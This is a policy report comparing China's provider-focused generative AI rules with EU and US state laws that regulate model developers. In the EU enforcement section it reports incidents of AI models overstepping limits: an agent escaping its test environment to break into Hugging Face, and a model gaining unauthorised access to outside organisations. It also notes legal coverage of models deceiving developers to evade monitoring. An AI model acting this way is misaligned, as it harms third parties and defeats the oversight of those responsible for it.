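# Service Providers or Model Developers: Who Is Held Responsible for AI Risk in China and the West

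## Who does what between training a model and using it

China's rules on generative AI place most duties on the service provider, the firm that offers a working AI service to the public, and treat that firm as the producer of the service's output. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois on the most powerful models, place duties on the model developer, the firm that trains the model. The regulated party is the person or firm that has a duty under a law and that the state can punish for breaching it. When one company both trains a model and runs the service, the choice between the two approaches makes little difference to who is held responsible. It matters when different firms do the two jobs, or when a developer uses a model without offering a public service.

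### The parties

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, so the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model. The model developer is the firm that trains the model and is the first to hold its weights. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) give OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*.

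The model then runs on machines supplied by a firm called the host. Developers often host their own models, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft host models for others. A business can also host a model itself. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a self-contained appliance on the user's premises.

A developer can keep its weights private and sell access to the model through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the host's servers and receive answers. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An integrator is a firm that builds a product on someone else's model, usually through an API, without changing the weights.

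Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of data to change how it behaves. For instance, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on medical records. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A downstream modifier is a firm or person that changes the weights of a model first trained by someone else. Williams and colleagues use a wider term, "downstream developer", which also covers firms that leave the weights unchanged and build software around the model to steer it. Some developers also sell fine-tuning over the API. The customer supplies the examples, but the altered weights stay on the host's servers.

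The user, who types the question, is at the end of the chain. The service provider is the firm that offers the user a working service. A developer, an integrator or a downstream modifier can fill this role, and one firm often has several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models, sells API access to them, runs ChatGPT, and operates a store where others share applications built on its models.

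"Provider" means different things in EU and Chinese law. The EU's AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as the firm that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act uses "downstream provider" for a firm that builds a model, its own or another's, into a working system, and "deployer" for an organisation that uses such a system in its work. In China, a "provider" is anyone who uses generative AI to provide services. The Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) reports that this includes services supplied through a programmable interface (API). A company that sells API access to its own model could therefore be a provider in both places, in Europe because it made the model and in China because it supplies the service.

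*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the full chain into seven stages at which a law could intervene, from chip design to use. The Chinese and Western approaches differ in the middle of the chain, in how they divide responsibility between the firm that trains a model and the firm that provides it to users.

### One model, four routes

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. This model took 300 times the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act gives as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. It is also above 10^25 FLOP, the point from which the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and puts it in a stricter class, "general-purpose model with systemic risk". But it is below the 10^26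 operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. The model reaches the world by four routes:

1. The developer runs its own chatbot on its own servers. It is developer, host and service provider at once.
2. A start-up calls the model over the API and sells a tutoring app. The start-up is the integrator and the service provider, and the developer is still the host.
3. The developer has also published the weights. A third firm downloads a copy, fine-tunes it and offers the result to its own customers from its own machines.
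4. The developer uses a newer, unreleased version inside the company to write software and run experiments. This internal use has no outside customers and no public service.

A start-up that builds on a model through its API does not become a developer by doing so. Haley Fine makes this point about California's law in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, explaining that such a company is calling an existing model and has not trained a new one.

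What each firm can see and change depends mostly on where the model's weights are stored. The table shows the usual arrangement for the three firms in the example. Contracts can change this arrangement, for instance when a developer promises business customers not to keep their conversations.

| | Developer | Start-up using the API | Firm with a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chooses it and can inspect all of it | Sees a description at most | Sees a description of the original data; chooses its own fine-tuning data |
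| Capability tests | Can run any test, before release and with safeguards off | Can test only the model as the API serves it | Can run any test on its copy, given the skill and money |
| Weights | Holds and changes them | Does not hold them; can sometimes order fine-tuning | Holds and changes its own copy |
| System instructions (standing text that tells the model how to behave in a product) | Writes them for its own chatbot | Writes them for its app | Writes them for its service |
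| Output filters (software that blocks some answers) | Runs them on its chatbot and its API | Can add its own on top | Can add or remove any |
| Logs of use | Sees traffic on its chatbot and API; none from downloaded copies | Sees its own app's traffic | Sees its own service's traffic |
| User identity | Knows its account holders and API customers, rarely the customers' users | Knows its own users, as far as they register | Knows its own users, as far as they register |
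| Withdrawal of access | Can close accounts and cut off API customers; cannot recall a download | Can close its users' accounts | Can close its users' accounts; can keep running its copy whatever the developer wants |

A separate host, such as a cloud company, usually controls the machines and can switch them off, though it may know little about what the model is doing on them. Users see only their own conversations. When a developer uses its model internally, it is the only party involved, and its staff are the users.

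Firms can share some of this knowledge. The AI Act requires developers to give firms that build on their models documentation about intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical design and the type and origin of the training data. According to the European Commission, this should let those firms understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but its list of contents has no separate item for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. Knowledge about users is also incomplete. The draft of China's measures would have required service providers to ask users for their real identities, but the final version dropped this, according to the Library of Congress. The final version instead requires a service agreement with registered users, and it forbids collecting unnecessary personal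 information.

### Three questions about a regulated party

We can judge any choice of whom to regulate by asking whether that party knows about the risk and can act on it, and whether the state can find and sanction that party.

Guidance for companies already uses knowledge and the power to act as criteria for assigning tasks. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives each task to the firms that have the information or ability to act on it constructively, could develop that ability, or have much more of it than others in the chain. But a firm may have knowledge without the power to act, or the reverse. The developer may know that its model can help with a cyberattack but be unable to switch off the copy that the third firm downloaded. The start-up can quickly close a user's account, but its staff may not recognise which chemistry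 questions are dangerous. Williams and colleagues find that firms that modify a model may not know enough about it to notice that they have weakened its safeguards, and that the original developer cannot foresee every modification.

A state can supervise a few companies more easily than thousands, and only a few can pay for the largest training runs. Many more parties modify or use existing models. Williams and colleagues reported in early 2025 that Hugging Face, a website from which people download models, held over 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. A regulator that had to watch all of these firms would need far more staff, and some firms might take the chance that it would never check them. Rules are also harder to enforce against parties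 abroad. The AI Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, though it exempts some open-source models that are not in the systemic-risk class. A regulator could not enforce such a requirement against an anonymous person who has downloaded a model's weights.

When a developer uses an unreleased model internally, there is hardly anyone else to hold responsible. The developer also knows the most about the model, has full control over it and is easy to find. But a regulator may not know the model exists unless the law requires the developer to report it.

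### The cheapest avoider

Economists would add that a duty should fall on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because society then gets the same safety for less money. Who that is depends on the harm, since some harms may be cheapest to prevent during training and others once a firm knows its customer and the task.

The idea of the cheapest avoider goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, and writers on AI have used it to reach different conclusions. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) argues that when a broker breaks securities law while using a generic model, the broker is much more likely than the developer to be the cheapest avoider. That seems right, because brokers already have to know those rules. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic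 analyses in which developers tend to be the cheapest avoiders, increasingly so as models become more autonomous or the knowledge gap between developer and operator widens. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about a breach of professional rules and the second is about catastrophes.

Work on more specific risks is divided in the same way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that fixing a model once is a more reliable way to stop it from reproducing sensitive training data than adding separate safeguards to every product built on it. When a firm adapts an open model to a particular purpose, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) would put liability first on that firm. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a theoretical model of the harm from false statements by AI systems. It finds that the best liability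 rule can vary as the technology develops, and that liability for operators can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system.

The idea of a single least-cost avoider assumes that the two parties' care are perfect substitutes, so that the total cost to society is lowest when one party spends something on care and the other spends nothing. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) explains this condition with the standard economic model of accidents, in which one party spends *x* on care, the other spends *y*, and the expected loss from accidents is *l(x, y)*. The goal is to minimize *l(x, y) + x + y*. Suppose a misuse of the tutoring app would cost society 100, and a filter would prevent it at a cost of 10 to the developer or 30 to the start-up. The developer should install the filter and the start-up should do nothing. If both install one, they spend 40 in total,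 although the developer's filter alone would have prevented the misuse for 10.

But care by one firm can also make care by the other more effective, and then both should take some. This is often the case with AI. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but only the start-up may notice that one customer has tried forty versions of the same request. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly argues that, for systems that carry out tasks with software tools, some risks appear only once a firm has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting, so risk management has to continue after the developer's part is over. An article in Fast Company Middle East goes further and rejects the search for one best-placed party. It argues that if the law binds only the firm that builds the final product, the developer may do less because it expects that firm to make up for it, and the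 product may end up no safer.

The threat of a lawsuit after an accident may not make a party take precautions, even when it is clearly the one that should. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that if the parties do not know each other's costs, they cannot tell in advance whom a court will blame. Each also benefits from the other's precautions, which make an accident, and so a claim against either, less likely. Both then spend too little on precautions. Fines for breaking a rule of conduct avoid this problem because a firm owes the fine whether or not an accident follows. This is an argument for regulation, though they acknowledge that they assume an ideal regulator and leave aside problems such as capture by industry.

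Their typical accident involves strangers who have no time to talk, such as two drivers. The start-up and the developer, however, have a contract and can agree on who filters what. The developer and someone who downloads the weights have at most a licence between them, and the developer may never learn that person's name.

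## How Chinese rules make the service provider answerable for what a model says

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are China's main rules on chatbots and other generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Four of their 24 articles determine who is responsible for what a model produces.

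### The articles that fix responsibility

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the translation reproduced in AGORA, applies the Measures to the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt. In *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) write that this gives developers a much lighter burden while they are still working on a model, and lets ordinary companies use generative AI to make their own staff more efficient with less worry about compliance.

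Article 22 defines a provider broadly. The definition includes firms that supply a service through an API, and it applies whether or not the provider trained the model.

Under Article 9, providers "bear responsibility as the producers of online information content". If a chatbot writes something illegal, the law treats the company that runs it much as it would treat the author of a web page. The article has no exception for answers that a user deliberately provoked or that came from a model another firm trained. This matters in China because many kinds of content are forbidden. Article 4 prohibits incitement to subvert the state, separatism, extremism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information", among other things, and requires services to uphold the Core Socialist Values.

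Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who break the law with its service.

A company that runs its own model can do all of this, but the start-up with the tutoring app cannot, because it does not have the model's weights. It can block a bad answer itself but has to ask the developer for any retraining.

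### What changed from the April draft

The CAC published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The final text is more lenient on almost every point.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Mentioned in the scope | Exempt if there is no service to the public |
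| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make content more accurate |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that the data are true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make the data more accurate |
| Illegal output | Provider must filter it and, within three months, retrain the model or take similar steps to prevent a repeat | Provider must stop it, correct the problem and report; no deadline for retraining |
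| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" |
| Fines set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | None |

It is not entirely clear how far the draft applied to research. Huang and colleagues' translation lists research, development and use of generative AI products separately from services to the public, which suggests that each was covered. The Chinese sentence runs them together, and one could also read it as covering research and development only where a public service follows. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025), a discussion paper by a scholar at Kobe University, describes the draft as covering everything from development to providing services, and the final text as an abrupt turn towards innovation. The exemption in Article 2 of the final text removed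 the doubt about research.

The changes to the draft reduced what a provider has to guarantee but kept the provider as the regulated party. The draft already held the provider responsible as the producer of the content and counted firms that supply a model through an API as providers.

The final text also kept some of the provider's responsibility for what goes into the model. The Library of Congress reported that it no longer made providers responsible for whether their training data came from legitimate sources. But Article 7 still requires providers to use data "and foundational models that have lawful sources". A firm that builds its service on someone else's model therefore has to consider where that model came from.

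### Producers, platforms and technical supporters

Article 9 of the Interim Measures uses the same term for a content producer as the CAC's 2020 Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem. Those rules prohibit producers from making illegal content and require platforms to manage what their users post.

A chatbot's user writes only the question, so the state can hold no author other than the company responsible for the answer. This distinguishes the company from a platform, which carries text that somebody else wrote. The rules could still have treated the company as a platform, since users start every conversation.

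Rules on "deep synthesis" came between the 2020 rules and the Interim Measures. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, speech, images and video, and it overlaps heavily with generative AI. The rules, 国家网信办's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023. They name two parties: the service provider, which offers deep synthesis to users, and the "technical supporter", which supplies the technology behind such a service.

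Article 19, as quoted in 站长之家's *网信办发布第四批深度合成服务算法备案信息 小米大语言模型算法等在列*, requires service providers to file their algorithms with the CAC if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and requires technical supporters to follow the same procedure. The CAC published its first list of filed algorithms in June 2023, with 41 from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Zhang (2023), in *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms*, reported that the list separated service providers from technical supporters.

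The fourth list, from February 2024, shows what the roles mean in practice. The phone maker vivo appears as service provider for its large language model, and the entry names the two apps in which people use it. Hongmian Xiaoice, a Beijing company, appears as technical supporter for a text generator that it sells to businesses, and its entry names no app.

One model can have both kinds of entry. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of ERNIE, the model developed by the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu filed as a service provider for the ERNIE app and website that consumers use, and separately as a technical supporter for the products it sells to business customers. Its role depends on how it supplies the model and to whom.

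The Interim Measures have no category for technical supporters. A developer that sells API access to the public is a provider under Article 22, though it may also be a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rules.

### Filing and registration

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This category covers nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public, according to Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process between April and June 2024.

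These lawyers described an older filing for algorithms in general, which is mostly a formality, and a newer, much harder one for generative AI. For the generative AI filing, the company submits documents that include a self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model until they are, sometimes through several rounds of fine-tuning. Most of the testing seems to concern political and other forbidden content.

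Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites lawyers' observations that many firms now only register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. For public chatbots, the interviews fit Sheehan's account better, since officials could test a product before launch and keep it offline. However, a company cannot formally fail and can only keep revising the model and trying again. The CAC publishes no figures on companies stuck at this stage. The lawyers also said the procedure kept changing, so some of these details may be out of date.

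Registration, the lighter procedure, is for apps and functions that directly call a model that has already gone through filing. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from Guangzhou's Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, explains that an application for filing goes from the provincial office of the CAC to the national one. Local offices handle registration themselves.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). New registrations now outnumber new filings, with 520 registrations and 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 330 and 446 in 2025. This suggests that a growing share of new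 services run on a model that someone else has already filed. The figures do not show how many models or companies there are, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

### How the duty reaches the developer

The difference between the two procedures gives developers a reason to file, because a filed model is much easier to sell to Chinese start-ups. A start-up can use the quick route only if the model it calls has a filing. Otherwise, it would presumably have to take the model through the full procedure, which requires documents about training that only the developer has. Article 19 of the Interim Measures adds to the problem by letting officials require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

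The CAC also requires apps already in operation to show users the name and the filing or registration number of the model they use, either prominently or on their product page. In October 2026, 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) reported that official records for several iPhones sold in China had begun to list three filing numbers, one for Apple's own AI service and two for models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An official who finds a forbidden answer on such a phone can look up which filed models could have produced it.

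The registration rule, the display rule, Article 7's requirement that models have lawful sources, and enforcement together push service providers to use filed models, although no article of the Interim Measures explicitly requires it. The first phase of the CAC's 2025 national campaign against AI misuse included action against unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

The way the first big Chinese chatbots reached the public suggests that China regulates AI models as well as applications, although people sometimes say it leaves models alone. Fan (2023), in *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*, reported that Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and others opened their models to the public on 31 August 2023 after receiving approval from the authorities. Most of these companies had trained the models themselves. When officials require a company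 to fine-tune its model before launch, they cause the model's weights to change, even if they are formally reviewing a service.

But the claim is right about models that never become a public service. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that China had 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online, in which case they had no reason to file. The Interim Measures also have no threshold for computing power, so a small model behind a public chatbot has to go through the procedure while a very large one that only its developer uses does not.

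### Later rules

China has added several rules since 2023. Most of the new duties again fall on firms that run services.

Labelling is the clearest example of a duty placed on the service provider. The English version of the deep synthesis rules on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, shows that they already required service providers to label output that could mislead the public, such as imitation voices or text that seems to come from a person. The Interim Measures refer back to this duty. In March 2025 the CAC issued fuller labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025. They name "network information service providers", a broader term than the one in the Interim Measures. These firms must add a visible label, such as a watermark reading "content generated by AI", and a hidden one in the file's metadata. According to Mondaq, China's main AI platforms all introduced labels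 when the rules took effect, and an alliance in Shanghai got more than 30 companies to test whether they could read each other's hidden labels. A developer can make labelling easier by building it into its model, but these rules do not name firms that only train models and run no service.

In October 2025 China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article mainly commits the state to supporting AI research and development while strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not make developers or service providers responsible for particular safety measures, though regulators could later build on it with rules for either.

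Rules on human-like interaction followed in July 2026. They cover services in which an AI system imitates a person, such as companion chatbots, so they again regulate the firm that runs the service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), another Han Kun commentary, treats these rules as the latest step in a system that is now largely in place. The first filings are appearing, with the CAC listing one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 as offering human-like interaction.

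### Penalties so far

Most penalties under Article 21 of the Interim Measures come from other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws provide no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Suspension could hurt a company that depends on its chatbot for income far more than the 100,000-yuan fine in the draft version of the Measures, but it would have little effect on a company that has no public service.

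Most of the administrative penalties in Mondaq's review of 2025 concerned content or missing filings and registrations. In June 2025, for example, the CAC's Shanghai office summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with virtual characters, because the characters had produced vulgar content. Such a summons is a formal meeting where officials tell a company what is wrong, and it is milder than a fine.

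The larger numbers come from clean-ups that officials ordered and platforms carried out. The Shanghai office directed 15 platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and the online shop Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled AI products, tools for cloning faces or voices without permission, and advertising and tutorials for them. By June 2025 the platforms had blocked or deleted more than 820,000 items, acted against more than 1,400 accounts and taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline. These totals include both products and posts about products, so we cannot tell from them how many service providers were penalised.

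App stores have also enforced permit rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) quotes the store's explanation that the apps lacked the permits that deep synthesis services need in China. The removal affected the firms that offered the apps there, while OpenAI, which had trained the models behind ChatGPT, was abroad.

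Article 20 of the final Measures, which was not in the draft, covers foreign companies that serve Chinese users directly. If a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the CAC notifies other bodies so that they can take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it. This lets the state stop the service without having to punish anyone abroad.

None of these cases involved help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Officials have used the system mainly against forbidden or vulgar content and against companies that did not file the required paperwork.

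### The four routes under Chinese rules

Suppose now that the developer in the earlier example is a Chinese company and that all its customers are in mainland China.

A model developer that runs its own chatbot is also the service provider, so it is responsible as the producer of everything the chatbot writes. It has to complete filing before launch. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the developer can carry out every step in Article 14 itself, including retraining the model.

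The start-up that calls the model over the API is also a provider, because it offers the tutoring app to the public. If the developer has filed the model, the start-up can register with the local office and display the model's name and number. The developer is probably a provider too, since Article 22 includes services supplied through an API. Both firms may then be responsible as producers of the same answer. The Interim Measures have no rule for dividing the responsibility, so this is left to their contract or a court. Officials are likely to approach the start-up first, because its name is on the app.

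A firm that downloads and fine-tunes a model becomes a provider as soon as it offers the result to the public. It is less clear whether the firm must make a new filing or only register. Registration is for apps that "directly" call the capabilities of a filed model, and a fine-tuned model is not quite the one officials tested, so the wording suggests a new filing. If the firm sells only to other businesses, it may fall outside the rules, though people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials sometimes include products for businesses. A developer that only publishes weights might not be a provider at all, because publishing weights is not obviously a "service" that generates content for the public.

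Article 2 exempts internal use, so the developer can run its newer model inside the company without filing it, however capable the model is. Ethics review might eventually narrow this gap. In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other ministries published draft rules on the ethics of AI research, which list projects that would need a second review by experts. According to Mondaq, the list includes research and development on highly autonomous decision-making systems. A developer working on such a system would need the review for its research even if it never planned a public service.

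## How EU and US state laws place duties on the developer

The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the newer US state laws apply mainly to the firm that trains the model, unlike China's Interim Measures. But the EU also has many rules for AI services, and California has some, so the contrast with China is smaller than the model rules alone suggest.

### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for developers. Article 53 covers everyone who develops a general-purpose model. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a developer to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The developer must also keep two sets of documents about the model. One is for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and both can ask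 to see it. The other is for integrators.

The official set of documents must describe how the developer trained and tested the model and include the evaluation results. The developer may leave trade secrets out of the set for integrators. A start-up that integrates the model could therefore comply with every rule and still know less about the model's dangerous capabilities than the AI Office does. Developers of some open-source models need not prepare either set, unless the model poses systemic risk.

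Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, adds duties for that stricter class. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave harmfully. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It must protect the model and the machines that hold it against attack, so that nobody steals the weights. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission that such a model exists.

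Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large risks in question: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Neither article sets a level of risk above which a developer may not release its model. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 contains much of the detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. A developer that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

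### What the Commission has done since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Fines for weak safety measures can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

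A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how this works in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how developers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how it runs a case that may end in a fine.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be the day the news became public. The Mondaq article divides the requests into two groups. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation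 and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

Two incidents from the summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, escaped its test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

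Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked both for more. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

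So far, the Commission seems only to have asked questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes in the same issue, several civil society groups and researchers urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked for officials who can check figures such as the computing power used in training.

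### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The summer's incidents happened while the companies were testing models, which exposed a gap in the Act. 张颖 (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the Act, a company also becomes a model's provider only by placing the model on the market. Read literally, these definitions mean that the duties in Articles 53 and 55 do not start until then. Constantin reports that lawyers made the same point to challenge the Commission's inquiry.

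But "placing on the market" covers more than a public launch. The European Commission also counts some internal use, such as running a model in a process essential to a product for customers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

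The literal reading is strongest for a model that a company only tests. It is weaker for a new version of a model already on sale, especially since Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development. The Commission can ask questions without settling whether the literal reading is correct, but a company that receives a fine could challenge it in court.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its coverage depends less on whether the developer has released anything. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by that developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

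The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

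A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company:

- decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduces those risks, and checks its measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased weights from theft or alteration
- responds to serious incidents
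- manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. California can penalise it for breaking its own framework, but the law does not specify how strict that framework must be.

All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which gives the state some information about models the public may never see. These summaries are due every three months by default, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule.

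Every frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, however. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's attack on another company, like those of summer 2026, might not count if nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It could still count if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

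SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection matters because regulators have few other sources of information about unreleased models. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

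The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, so public embarrassment may be a stronger incentive to comply than the penalty.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law on who is regulated. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version instead requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027.

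Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also targets developers. 张颖 points out that it expressly names development among the activities that bring a company under the law. She also describes yearly outside audits as one way the new state laws reach the training process. California's law has no such audit. It only requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, so an audit would give the state a check that does not depend wholly on the company's own account.

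All three laws still tie many disclosures to a model's release, as 张颖 observes of this group of laws more generally. Authorities may therefore learn about internal risks only some time after they arise, through periodic summaries or audits.

### Why these laws chose the developer

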